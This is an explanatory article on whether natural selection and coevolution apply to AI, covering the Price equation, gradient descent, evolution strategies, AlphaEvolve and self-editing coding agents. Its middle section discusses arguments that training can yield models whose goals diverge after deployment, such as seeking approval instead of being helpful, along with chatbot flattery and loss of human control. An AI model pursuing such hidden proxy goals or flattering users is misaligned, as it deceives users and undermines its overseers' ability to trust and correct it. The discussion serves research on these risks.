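# Human–AI coevolution and whether natural selection applies to trained AI systems

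## What do selection and coevolution mean, and how did they come to be applied to machines?

Human–AI coevolution is the idea that people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems change in response to each other. People pick up new habits, words and skills from the systems they use, and developers rebuild the systems to suit their users. Some writers mean only this. Others make the stronger claim that AI systems form populations that change by natural selection, as living things do, so biology can help predict what AI will become. Whether the stronger claim holds depends on what natural selection and coevolution require, which biologists had worked out fairly exactly long before chatbots existed.

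### Natural selection without genes

Natural selection is change in a population because heritable differences between its members affect how many copies or offspring they leave. Biologists and philosophers often start from a summary by the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions:

1. **Variation.** Members of the population differ in form, internal workings or behaviour.
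2. **Differential fitness.** Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates. Fitness here means the number of copies or offspring a variant leaves, relative to others. It has nothing to do with health or merit.
3. **Heredity.** Offspring tend to resemble their parents.

Lewontin's 1970 wording of the heredity condition required fitness itself to be heritable, which is more than evolution by natural selection needs. The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith gives a counterexample. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and height runs in families, but in the next generation height has no effect on number of offspring. The population has become taller even though fitness was not heritable. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) concludes that it is enough for the trait to be heritable. Lewontin's later versions allow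 for this.

Lewontin pointed out that the list does not include genes. A population will change whether parents pass on their traits through chromosomes, other material in the cell, or teaching, as long as offspring resemble their parents. The list does not include scarcity either. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can eat, the strain that divides faster will still become more common.

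Lewontin describes an experiment in which selection acted on molecules instead of organisms. The molecular biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put a strand of RNA into a test tube with its chemical building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced variants, and under some conditions a variant was copied faster and took over the mixture. In the presence of a chemical that slows copying, one mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes, while the original took 4.1. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. The mutant was fitter only in a particular environment, and any claim that an AI system is "fit" needs the same qualification.

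Godfrey-Smith rejects some other requirements that people often read into the theory. Variation need not be random, so selection can act on changes that an engineer makes on purpose. Copies need not be exact, as long as parent and offspring are more alike than two individuals drawn at random from their generations. He also sees no deep theoretical divide, within biology, between natural selection and artificial selection, in which people decide which variants reproduce. But he is mostly unwilling to count culling alone as natural selection. If a disease kills one type faster than another and no individuals reproduce, the mix of types changes, but only part of the process has taken place.

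All this makes the conditions easy to meet, perhaps too easy. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich call them a minimal definition and use a later framework from Godfrey-Smith to argue that a process can be more or less Darwinian.

### The Price equation

The three conditions define when selection occurs, but not how much of an observed change is due to it. Biologists calculate that with an equation by George Price, who left an engineering job at IBM to work on evolution. Price wanted a theory of selection that would cover "chemical, sociological, genetical, and every other kind". Frank (1995), in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics*, sets out the derivation, which splits the total change into the part due to selection and the remainder.

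Divide the starting population into types. Type $i$ makes up a share $q_i$ of the population, has trait value $z_i$, and leaves $w_i$ copies per member. Let $\Delta z_i$ be the average difference between the copies of type $i$ and their parents. After one round of copying, the descendants of type $i$ make up a share $q_i w_i/\bar{w}$ of the new population, where $\bar{w}$ is mean fitness, and their average trait value is $z_i + \Delta z_i$. Add these up over all types, subtract the old mean, rearrange, and the result is the Price equation:

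$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{E(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

$\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)$ is the covariance of fitness and trait, which is positive when types with higher trait values leave more copies. $E$ is an average over the starting population. The change in the mean trait equals a selection term, which reflects which types left more copies, plus a transmission term, which reflects how copies differ from their parents.

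Suppose two equally common types have trait values 1 and 3 and leave 1 and 3 copies respectively. The initial mean trait and the mean fitness are both 2. The new population has one member with value 1 and three with value 3, so its mean trait is 10/4, or 2.5. The equation gives the same rise of 0.5, which is the covariance of 1 divided by the mean fitness of 2. If every copy also loses 0.2 in transmission, the transmission term is −0.2 and the mean rises only to 2.3.

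The example also shows why Lewontin's list has to include heredity. Suppose the copies inherit nothing of their parents' trait and all have the old average value of 2. Copies of the low type are then 1 higher than their parents, and copies of the high type are 1 lower. Since the high type leaves three times as many copies, the transmission term is −0.5, which exactly cancels the selection term. The population's average stays at 2 even though the high type reproduced more.

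The average can also rise from 2 to 2.5 without selection. This happens if each type leaves two copies and every copy is 0.5 higher than its parent. Someone who saw only the two averages could not tell this case from the original one. Similarly, when the average test score rises from one generation of AI models to the next, the better models may have had more successors, or engineers may have improved every successor.

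Some biologists have called the equation empty. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) reports a comparison with a footballer who, asked how his team will win, answers "by scoring more goals than the other team". Gardner agrees that the equation is true by definition and predicts nothing by itself, but he values it as a definition of selection that applies to both living and non-living things. Frank explains that the equation gives the next mean but not the covariance needed to calculate the one after that, so forecasting requires more than the equation.

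A positive selection term in the Price equation does not prove that the trait caused the success. *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* argues that the equation's terms have a causal meaning only if one adds assumptions about what causes what. For example, if the most polite chatbot also comes free with every phone, politeness will covary with fitness even if it contributes nothing to it.

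### Strict and loose coevolution

Coevolution needs two populations rather than the one discussed so far, and for most of its history the word has had both a strict and a loose sense. It probably first appeared in print in 1958, in Charles Mode's model of plants and the fungi that infect them. In 1964 Paul Ehrlich and Peter Raven used it for a much slower and more vaguely defined process. A group of plants evolves a new defence and branches into many species, and later some insects overcome the defence and branch out too. This can happen without any particular plant and insect species adapting to each other.

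The ecologist Daniel Janzen objected to this in 1980, in a short piece called "When is it coevolution?". He defined coevolution as a trait in one population evolving in response to a trait in a second population, which then evolves in response to that change. Yoder, in *Don't ask "when is it coevolution?" — ask "how?"*, points out that many biologists have since added the requirement that the two sides change at the same time. Janzen's concern was that two species can suit each other very well because each already had the right traits when they met, so a good fit is weak evidence that either shaped the other.

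Strict coevolution is hard to demonstrate even in animals and plants. Monarch butterflies feed on milkweeds and store the plants' poisons. The two are a textbook example of coevolution, yet 16 years passed between the study that measured selection on the plant's poisons and the one that measured selection on the butterfly's ability to handle them. Nobody has measured selection in both directions between yuccas and the moths that pollinate them. Laboratory studies of bacteria and the viruses that infect them have been more successful. Given this record, Yoder would rather have biologists describe the various ways species evolve together than test each case against the strict definition. But even Yoder's broader usage requires evidence that each species shaped the other's evolution. The biologists Douglas Futuyma and Montgomery Slatkin wrote in 1983 that without some such limit, coevolution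 "becomes equivalent to evolution".

AI researchers use "coevolution" even more loosely. In *Human-AI Coevolution*, Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023) define it as a process in which humans and AI algorithms continuously influence each other. Their main example is the recommender system, the software that suggests videos, products or driving routes. Developers train the recommender on data about people's choices, its suggestions affect people's next choices, and those choices become new training data. This definition doesn't require copies, heredity or differences in fitness. One person and one recommender could coevolve in this sense, as could two friends who pick up each other's phrases.

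The loose sense of coevolution is legitimate, and Pedreschi and colleagues collect evidence that recommenders affect how people behave. But evidence of coevolution in the loose sense is not enough to support conclusions that need the strict one, such as that AI systems will come to compete for survival, because a feedback loop can run for years without selection acting on either side.

### What can change in people, and what changes in AI

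"People are changing" can mean three things. *Individual learning* is change within one lifetime, as when someone learns to phrase requests to a chatbot or loses the ability to spell without help. *Cultural evolution* is change in socially learned behaviour and ideas through variation, copying and selective retention, as when a way of phrasing requests spreads through an office because it works. *Genetic evolution* is change in how common different gene variants are. For natural selection to cause it in response to AI, people with certain variants would have to have more children because of AI.

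The three differ in what gets passed on. Farmer and Belin (1991), in *Artificial Life*, an essay on the prospect of living machines, note that children do not inherit their parents' exercised muscles or the wisdom their parents gained from experience. But people can pass on acquired knowledge through language and writing, so culture evolves far faster than genes. Chatbots have been in wide use for about four years, a small part of one human generation, so genetic evolution is a poor candidate for explaining anything people have done in that time. A claim of strict coevolution between people and today's AI therefore has to rest on cultural evolution on the human side.

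On the AI side, the thing that changes is usually a model, such as a large language model, which is developed in stages. It begins as a network whose weights, the numbers that determine what it does, are random. In *pretraining*, developers train it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, using gradient descent to repeatedly shift the weights in the direction that most reduces the error. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is not yet a good assistant. Developers then train it further in *fine-tuning*. A common method is to ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a second model to predict those preferences, and adjust the first model until its answers score well. In *deployment*, the company copies the finished weights onto many machines and lets the public use the model. Eventually a *successor* replaces it. Developers may start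 the successor from the old weights, or they may start from random ones and carry over only code, data and training methods, sometimes including text that the old model wrote. Either way, the two models belong to one lineage, a line in which each member derives something from an earlier one.

"Reproduction" in this account could refer to several steps, such as copying weights at deployment or passing a training recipe from one model to the next. Identical copies on a company's servers provide no variation, whereas a successor may differ greatly from its parent, and its parentage may be unclear. Applying Lewontin's conditions therefore requires first choosing a unit of selection, meaning the thing that varies, is copied and is selected.

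### From Butler's letter to artificial life

The comparison between machines and species is nearly as old as Darwin's book. Samuel Butler, later known as a novelist, read *On the Origin of Species* in New Zealand, and on 13 June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper, *The Press*, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pen name Cellarius. The letter is part joke and part warning. Butler treats the pocket watch as a descendant of bulky thirteenth-century clocks, and suggests that some machines, like animals, carry useless parts left over from their ancestors. He writes that usefulness to people has played the part among machines that natural selection plays among plants and animals. In modern terms that is artificial selection, since people chose which designs to build again.

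Butler expected people eventually to become to machines what the horse and the dog are to people. He guessed that the machines would be kind masters, because "their existence is as dependent upon ours as ours is upon the lower animals". They would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. He acknowledged that people eat sheep, but answered that machines cannot eat people. He thought the dependence would last only until machines had reproductive organs of their own, which people would be eager to give them. The letter ends with a call for war to the death against every machine.

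Much of Butler's letter does not follow from Darwin. Boudry and Friederich note that many early forecasts of machine evolution assumed that evolution drives life towards greater perfection, and Butler's certainty that machines would end up superior seems to reflect this assumption. Lewontin's conditions do not imply any such progress. The part of the letter that has lasted is the link it draws between how machines treat people and who controls the machines' reproduction.

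Farmer and Belin's essay, which first circulated in 1990, also centres on that link. J. Doyne Farmer was a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and Alletta Belin was a lawyer. They wrote during a period of enthusiasm for "artificial life", the attempt to build systems that behave like living things, and expected artificial organisms to appear within fifty to a hundred years. Some of their contemporaries were already predicting a "co-evolution" of carbon-based and silicon-based life in the coming century, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990).

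Farmer and Belin's best existing example was the computer virus, which uses its host's resources to copy itself. But they noted that random changes to a virus's code nearly always broke it, so viruses evolved mainly because human programmers rewrote them. They thought the same was true of technology in general. Cars "evolve" because people revise the blueprints, and the early stages of artificial life would be a partnership in which one species edits the other's genome for the benefit of both.

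Farmer and Belin expected this evolution to be very fast. An engineer who finds an improvement can write it straight into the next version, so machines can inherit acquired traits, as the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck wrongly believed animals do. They also expected artificial organisms to become able to modify their own genomes as they became more intelligent. Farmer and Belin worried most about self-reproducing weapons, because people might agree to dismantle them and find that they no longer could.

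The argument has since been applied to language models, though these are not the organisms Farmer and Belin had in mind. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, open with Butler's sentence about dependence. In their account, AI lineages replicate through deployment and distillation (training one model to imitate another), vary through training, and compete for computing power, money and attention. Lo and Zhao doubt that dependence is enough to make Butler right, because a lineage that helps people must supply all the resources for that help itself, while rival lineages that give no help may benefit just as much from a thriving human population.

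## Is training by gradient descent a form of natural selection?

The set of weights in a single training run is the smallest thing in AI that might evolve, but an ordinary run does not meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection because it has no population and no reproduction. Training does look a lot like adaptation. Gradient descent changes the weights many thousands of times, most of the changes reduce the error a little, and the finished model can do things that nobody programmed into it. Under some conditions, gradient descent and natural selection even change a trait by almost exactly the same amount. The difference between the two processes matters because a well-known argument for expecting dangerous AI treats training as a repeat of human evolution.

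### One formula for selection and learning

The biologist whose derivation of the Price equation appears above returned to it thirty years later. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses it to write natural selection, gradient descent and Bayesian updating in a single form:

$$\Delta\theta = \mathbf{M}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\xi}$$

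Here $\theta$ is a list of numbers, either the average traits of a population or the weights of one model, and $\Delta\theta$ is how much $\theta$ changes in one round. The terms on the right have a meaning in both evolutionary biology and machine learning.

| Term | In a biological population | In training |
|---|---|---|
| Force, $\mathbf{f}$ | How steeply fitness rises with each trait | How steeply performance rises with each weight (the gradient) |
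| Metric, $\mathbf{M}$ | How much the traits vary, separately and together | The step size, sometimes adjusted for how sharply the error surface bends |
| Bias, $\mathbf{b}$ | Changes in traits during transmission from parent to offspring | Mainly momentum, which keeps the weights moving the way they moved before |
| Noise, $\boldsymbol{\xi}$ | Luck in who survives and reproduces | Randomness from computing each step on a small sample of the data |

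The metric is the least familiar of these. In biology, it is the available variation, and the response to selection is the force multiplied by this variation. Selection cannot make a herd taller if all its members are the same height, however useful height would be. In training, an engineer chooses the metric. Plain gradient descent multiplies the slope by a fixed step size, while Newton's method takes longer steps where the error surface curves less and shorter ones where it curves more. Frank considers how an algorithm gets its metric to be one of the main differences between algorithms.

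The product $\mathbf{M}\mathbf{f}$ comes from the Price equation. The covariance of fitness and trait equals the slope of the line that best predicts fitness from the trait, multiplied by the trait's variance. As the population concentrates around one point, that slope approaches the gradient there. Frank observes that the slope and the metric are enough to calculate this part of the update. The shares of the different types aren't needed, so the formula also works for a single model with no population.

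Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising beliefs from evidence, fits even more directly. Each hypothesis corresponds to a type, and its probability to that type's share of the population. A hypothesis's new probability is its old probability multiplied by how well it predicted the data relative to the average, just as a type's new share is its old share multiplied by its relative fitness.

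A model with one weight is enough to compare selection with gradient descent. Let the error be $(\theta - 3)^2$, so that the best value of the weight is 3, and start at 0. The error there falls by 6 for each unit of $\theta$, so a gradient step of size 0.1 moves the weight to 0.6. Now replace the single model with a population, spread in a bell curve around 0 with variance 0.1, whose members leave copies in proportion to $\exp(-(\theta-3)^2)$. The copies are exact. Multiplying the bell curve by this fitness gives another bell curve, and if $V$ is the original variance, the new mean is

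$$\frac{6V}{1+2V}$$

With $V = 0.1$, selection moves the mean to 0.5, which is 17% less than the 0.6 that gradient descent reached. When the variance and step size are both 0.01, the gap is only 2%, because selection moves the mean to 0.0588 and gradient descent moves the weight to 0.06.

The two methods give different results because they use the slope at different places. Gradient descent uses the slope at 0, which is 6. Selection in effect averages the slope over the whole population, giving more weight to members that leave more copies, and those members lie nearer to 3, where the error curve is flatter. This average is 5 when the population's variance is 0.1 and 5.88 when it is 0.01. The slope varies less between members of a narrower population, so as the variance approaches 0, the average approaches 6, the slope that gradient descent uses.

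Selection and gradient descent match for one small round, but their results can differ over many rounds because selection reduces variation. In the example, the first round lowers the variance from 0.1 to 0.083. Without mutation to replace the lost variation, the population average reaches 2.0 after ten rounds, while ten gradient steps of size 0.1 reach 2.68. Frank makes the same point about living populations, which lose variation fastest in the direction of strongest selection and may then take a long time to recover it.

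### Training a network by random mutation

The connection also works in the other direction, since enough random mutation amounts to gradient descent. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved this for a very simple procedure:

1. Take one neural network and add a small random number to every weight.
2. If the error falls, keep the change.
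3. If the error rises, keep the change with a probability that drops as the damage grows. Otherwise restore the old weights.
4. Repeat.

The procedure never calculates a gradient, but when the mutations are small, the weights follow the gradient plus random jitter, and averaging over many runs removes the jitter. Mutations scatter in all directions, but those that point downhill are kept slightly more often, and the sideways movements cancel out on average. The effective step size is $\beta\sigma^2/2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the mutations and $\beta$ sets how strictly the procedure rejects harmful ones. If it rejects every harmful mutation, the average direction stays the same, but the step length no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

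Whitelam and colleagues adapted the proof from a 1990s result about simulated particles, and their simulations showed the correspondence in shallow and deep networks. The proof does not cover richer evolutionary methods, such as ones where networks exchange parts or mutations rewire the network. The researchers also stress that "a population of individuals is not required".

Mutating one network at a time would be too slow for a large language model. *Evolution strategies* (ES) are a family of methods from the 1970s that test many mutants at once and combine the results. Until recently, few researchers thought ES could work on models with billions of weights. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) showed that they could, at least for fine-tuning. In each round, the program makes 30 variants of the model by adding random noise to all its weights, and scores each variant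 on the task. It then adds up the 30 sets of noise, multiplying each by how far its variant scored above or below average, and shifts the original weights slightly in the resulting direction. Earlier work had used 10,000 or more variants per round for models a thousand times smaller.

The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. A model with 3 billion weights went from 10.0% correct to 60.5%. The best result from reinforcement learning, the usual gradient-based method for such tasks, was 32.5%.

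That lead has not held up. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, compared ES with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question and a gradient step makes the better ones more likely. GRPO scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, usually by a few points. Both teams had trained the same model, with 1.5 billion weights, on Countdown. Qiu and colleagues reported 37.3% for ES and 14.8% for GRPO, whereas Abdi and colleagues got 53.0% and 56.4%. GRPO's score changed much more between the two studies than ES's did, so much of the original lead probably came from poor tuning of GRPO. Still, ES came close to GRPO without computing a gradient.

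Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, trained a small language model from scratch this way, with populations of up to 1,048,576. It predicted text slightly better than a model trained with ordinary gradients, at 3.40 bits per byte against 3.58, where lower is better. The two models had different designs, so the result shows that the method can work, but not that it is better. Sarkar and colleagues also proved that the ES update turns into the gradient as models grow when the noise on each weight shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of weights. The noise has to shrink because small changes to billions of weights add up to a large displacement, and the variants have to stay close enough together for the error surface between them to look straight. This is the same narrow population as in the one-weight example. *EGGROLL, Unrolled*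 (2026), a later analysis of the same method, covers models of up to 14 billion weights.

All of these results concern the average direction of change, and the resulting models can still be very different. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a model with 4 billion weights on four tasks in a row, with either ES or GRPO. With 100 rounds per task, the two methods reached broadly similar accuracy, but ES moved the weights about 90 to 100 times further, in a direction almost at right angles to GRPO's.

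Hoy and colleagues explain this as a random walk. Most of the noise in any one variant has no effect on its score, but with only 30 variants the irrelevant parts do not cancel completely, and the remainder builds up. Their theory predicts a squared distance of $\alpha^2 dT/N$ after $T$ rounds, where $\alpha$ is the step size, $d$ the number of weights, and $N$ the number of variants. With their settings ($\alpha = 0.00075$, $N = 30$) and 4 billion weights, the predicted distance after 100 rounds is about 87, and they measured 87.28. When they blended the two sets of weights in various proportions, the blends worked about as well as the originals, which fits the idea that both methods found much the same improvement and ES added a lot of irrelevant movement.

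Biologists would recognise this as genetic drift, in which traits that don't affect fitness change at random, and change more in small populations. In a language model, drift harms abilities outside the training task. Over the four tasks, the ES model's score on a broad test of general knowledge fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO model's rose to 78.3%. Abdi and colleagues saw similar forgetting within a single task, where their ES model kept getting worse on a test of common sense even after it had stopped improving at Countdown. So anyone who uses an evolutionary process to predict the side effects of gradient training could be badly wrong, even when the direction of improvement is the same for both.

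### Does a training run meet Lewontin's conditions?

Frank describes his formula as "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts" and does not present it as evidence that models reproduce. The formula is based on the Price equation, which Frank (2017), in *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation*, applies to anything with shares that add up to one, including the proportions of people who travel by car and by train. A process can therefore fit the equation without anything in it having offspring.

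When the original Price equation is applied to an ordinary training run, the selection term is zero, because the population is a single model and fitness cannot covary with a trait when there is only one value of each. The whole change in the weights therefore counts as transmission. Frank gets a force term for a single model only by imagining a population, letting its variance shrink to zero, and replacing that variance with the engineer's step size. This is mathematically legitimate, but an ordinary training run contains no such population.

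Gradient descent also fails to meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. At each step the new weights overwrite the old ones, so there is only one variant at a time, with no others to differ from it in fitness or leave fewer copies. Heredity is the only condition with an obvious counterpart, because each version of the weights closely resembles the one before. But that resemblance is not enough to establish heredity, since a stone wearing smooth in a river also resembles its earlier self.

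Gradient descent does not count as selection because it has no population whose members leave different numbers of copies. People often mention two further differences, but neither is decisive by Godfrey-Smith's standards. First, gradient descent calculates which way to change each weight, whereas mutations arise without regard to what would help. A population of models could still evolve by selection if the changes were calculated. Second, people choose the loss function, the formula for the error that training reduces. That would make any selection in a training run artificial, but it would still be selection.

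The mutation methods come closer to meeting this standard. In the procedure of Whitelam and colleagues, a parent and one mutant compete for a single place, which is about the smallest Darwinian process possible. Evolution strategies have real variation and real differences in success, but their heredity is strange. With the settings in Hoy and colleagues' experiments, a variant that scores one standard deviation above average passes on about one sixtieth of what made it different. If a variant scores below average, the program moves the weights away from it, so its offspring resemble its opposite, which doesn't happen in biology.

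Reinforcement learning is a mixed case too. In GRPO, the model tries several answers instead of copying a known right one, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If the unit of selection is the answer instead of the model, there is a varied population, and success changes how common each type of answer is. But the gradient step changes weights that all answers share, so rewarding one answer also changes the chances of answers the model has never tried. Selection on answers is therefore a fair description of only part of the process.

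The common worry that natural selection will make AI selfish therefore does not apply inside a training run, where a set of weights has no rivals to outbreed. Arguments for that worry depend on a population outside the run. Boudry and Friederich report that Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, finds one in the competing models of different companies and their successive generations. The way gradient descent works does not settle whether he is right.

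### The argument from human evolution to misaligned AI

The best-known inference from evolution to AI is that training might produce an AI that scores well during training but has aims of its own. Natural selection favoured humans who left more descendants, but it produced a species that cares about food, sex, friendship and much else, and that uses contraception when it wants sex without children. The inference requires only that both processes repeatedly adjust a system to score well by some outside standard, so training need not be selection in Lewontin's sense.

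In 2019 Evan Hubinger and his co-authors introduced technical terms for the argument. They called the training process a base optimiser, and a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal a mesa-optimiser. They used natural selection as an example of the first and humans as an example of the second. They warned that the mesa-optimiser's goal might match the base optimiser's throughout training and diverge from it later.

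Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the argument at the centre of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their thesis, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), is that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build. They explain the mechanism in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement. Squirrels that hid nuts survived more winters, but a squirrel cannot understand winter, let alone reproduction, so it could not have worked out that hiding nuts would help it have descendants. It evolved an urge to hide nuts instead. In the same way, humans evolved a taste for sugar rather than a desire for good nutrition. Such an urge is a *proxy*, meaning that it correlated with reproductive success in the environment where it evolved. Once humans were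 clever enough to make sweets, their taste for sugar began to harm their health.

Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent works the same way, because it strengthens whatever internal mechanism improves behaviour soonest. They add that the training data are ambiguous. If people reward answers they find helpful, the data fit "be helpful" and "get people to say you were helpful" equally well. A model may learn either goal, and the difference may not show until it has new options, as with sugar.

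The most influential objection comes from the AI researcher Quintin Pope. He was mainly arguing against the "sharp left turn", a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities suddenly leap ahead and the methods that kept it safe stop working. Writers who expect such a moment often cite the sudden rise of human civilisation. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that human evolution had two levels of learning and AI training does not. Natural selection changes genomes, which build brains, and each brain then learns for a lifetime. Pope estimates that a brain, at two updates per second for 20 years, makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step of natural selection. Almost everything it learned is lost at death, except what culture passes on. Civilisation rose rapidly when culture began to save some of that learning. AI developers have no comparable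 loss to eliminate, since they put most of their computing power directly into training one large model.

Pope uses the same distinction against the contraception example. People learn what to want throughout their lives, from their own rewards and mistakes, and someone who grows up with contraception learns in a world that has it. Pope therefore treats ancestral and modern humans as different training runs of a similar system, whereas the usual account treats them as one system that natural selection trained on the savannah and that then misbehaved in the modern world. On Pope's view, the example does not show a trained system failing when its surroundings change, which is what the argument about AI requires.

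This objection seems right about contraception but is weaker against the example of sugar. Babies do not have to learn to like sweetness, because natural selection built that reward into them as a proxy. However, if training corresponds to a lifetime of learning, then an inborn reward corresponds to the reward that developers write, which they can read and change. The sugar example then becomes a warning about choosing rewards carelessly, and is weaker evidence about whether a well-chosen reward would produce the intended aims.

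Pope goes further and concludes that people should stop citing evolution at all when they forecast AI. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that an episode can still be evidence after it has been explained, and that almost every historical comparison would fail Pope's test. A character in *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about AI risk, defends the comparison by arguing that evolution is the only known case of an outer process producing a general intelligence. That is a reason to study the case closely, but a single case can show that something is possible without showing how likely it is.

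Others disagree about which human process training resembles. Pope compares it to learning within a lifetime. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, compares it to evolution instead, partly because a neural network is typically trained first and used afterward, while people never stop learning. If so, the worry about changed surroundings applies better to AI than to people, because a developer who fixes the weights and releases the model has trained it in one environment and deployed it in another.

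Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the two processes differ, and think the difference makes matters worse. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another part of their supplement, they point out that a human genome holds about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. The instructions for a whole brain had to fit in that space, so natural selection favoured simple solutions. The simplest way for an animal to look like a good friend may be to be one. Gradient descent adjusts billions of weights directly and has room for a huge number of separate patterns of conversation, so it can produce a model that sounds friendly in every situation covered in training but isn't a friend.

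*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient*, a critique of the book, uses the same fact about capacity to support the opposite conclusion. It argues that training is more like breeding dogs than like natural selection, because developers choose both the environment and the reward. A breeder has to wait for useful mutations. Unlike a dog's genome, which has no room for a concept such as "what people want from a companion", a language model has that concept, and further training can connect it to what the model does. The essay concedes that understanding an aim is different from having it, and it also imagines superintelligent dogs that replace humanity with better owners.

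Both sides agree that gradient descent can put far more detail into a model than natural selection can put into a genome. They disagree about whether that detail will amount to the intended aim or to many behaviours that merely imitate it, and facts about human evolution cannot settle that disagreement.

Flattery in chatbots is a more direct test. Yudkowsky and Soares treat it as a modern version of the squirrel's urge, in which developers wanted helpful models and got models with a drive to please. According to the breeding essay, the cause is the developers' objective, since they also wanted customers to enjoy using the product and rewarded the models accordingly. If the essay is right, flattery should fade when developers stop rewarding it, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares's view implies that correcting the reward will tend to replace one proxy with another that is harder to notice.

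## Where in AI development do copies vary, inherit and compete?

An ordinary training run has no population, but AI development as a whole contains several. Some engineers run software that breeds programs. Thousands of developers adapt the same open models, whose weights anyone can download. Companies replace each model with a successor, and users copy one another's prompts. How well natural selection describes these populations depends on what counts as an individual, what its offspring inherit and who makes the copies.

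| Population | Individual | Generation | What offspring inherit | Fitness | Who controls copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate solutions in an evolutionary search | A program, or the code of an agent | One round of editing and testing | Source code | How many new versions the search builds from it | Search software, following rules that engineers wrote |
| Fine-tuned descendants of open models | A published set of weights | One fine-tuning run | Weights, plus some labels and documentation | How many further models developers derive from it | Any developer who downloads it |
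| Successive commercial model families | A released model | One release | Data, code and training methods, sometimes weights | How much later models take from it | The company, though rivals can imitate its outputs |
| Agents, prompts and templates | A prompt, template or agent set-up | One act of copying, with or without changes | Text and settings | How many copies and adaptations users make | Users and the sites where they share them |

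Fitness in the table again means number of descendants. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) makes a similar comparison between biology and AI, but matches reproductive fitness with an AI system's performance. Better performance leads to more descendants only where performance decides what gets copied, as it does by design in software that breeds programs. Elsewhere, a model can do well on every test and still have few descendants because its licence forbids changes or most developers cannot afford to run it.

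Families of commercial models are the hardest to fit to Lewontin's conditions. Successive models differ, and each resembles the one before because the company reuses data, code and methods. But within one company a new model usually replaces the old one, much as new weights overwrite old ones during training, so selection has few coexisting variants to act on. Rival companies' models do form a population, but it is small enough that one firm's luck can matter more than the traits of its models. Offspring are also hard to count, because the many identical copies of a popular model leave no successors of their own. A trait persists only if developers carry it into the next model.

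Prompts and agents fit the conditions for natural selection better. An agent is a language model combined with software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. Its behaviour depends partly on written instructions, which users can copy, change and pass on. Text copies exactly, so heredity is strong, and a template that many people copy becomes more common. This is cultural evolution, like the spread of a recipe. But a pointless instruction can spread because it is in the same template as a useful one, just as a chatbot's politeness can spread because the chatbot comes free with every phone.

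### Programs that breed programs

The clearest cases of selection in AI occur in software that engineers built to imitate it. Google DeepMind (2025) announced one such system, AlphaEvolve, which searches for better algorithms by evolving computer programs. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs and scores each candidate program. A language model then takes some of the better programs from a database and rewrites parts of them, a step that *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares to mutation. The evaluator scores the new programs. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs with top scores return to the database, although the system also tries to preserve some variety in features such as length. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) adds that when the database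 is full, it ranks its programs and deletes some to make room.

AlphaEvolve meets all of Lewontin's conditions. Its programs differ, those with better scores have more offspring, and each child keeps much of its parent's code. The language model's changes are far from random, but the conditions do not require random variation. Google DeepMind has also used AlphaEvolve to cut the training time of its Gemini models, which power AlphaEvolve, by about 1%.

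In AlphaEvolve, the language model edits the population from outside. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a population of coding agents that edit themselves. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead:

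1. The archive starts with a single agent, which consists of a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files.
2. The search software picks a parent from the archive. A higher test score improves an agent's chances, and each child it already has reduces them, but no agent's chance falls to zero.
3. The parent reads the logs of its own test, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code. The result is a new agent.
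4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On the main test, the strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. The software discards the rest.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On the full Polyglot test, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agent had scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that the search used to compare agents. A drop on the full test is expected, because picking the top scorer on a small test favours lucky agents as well as good ones.

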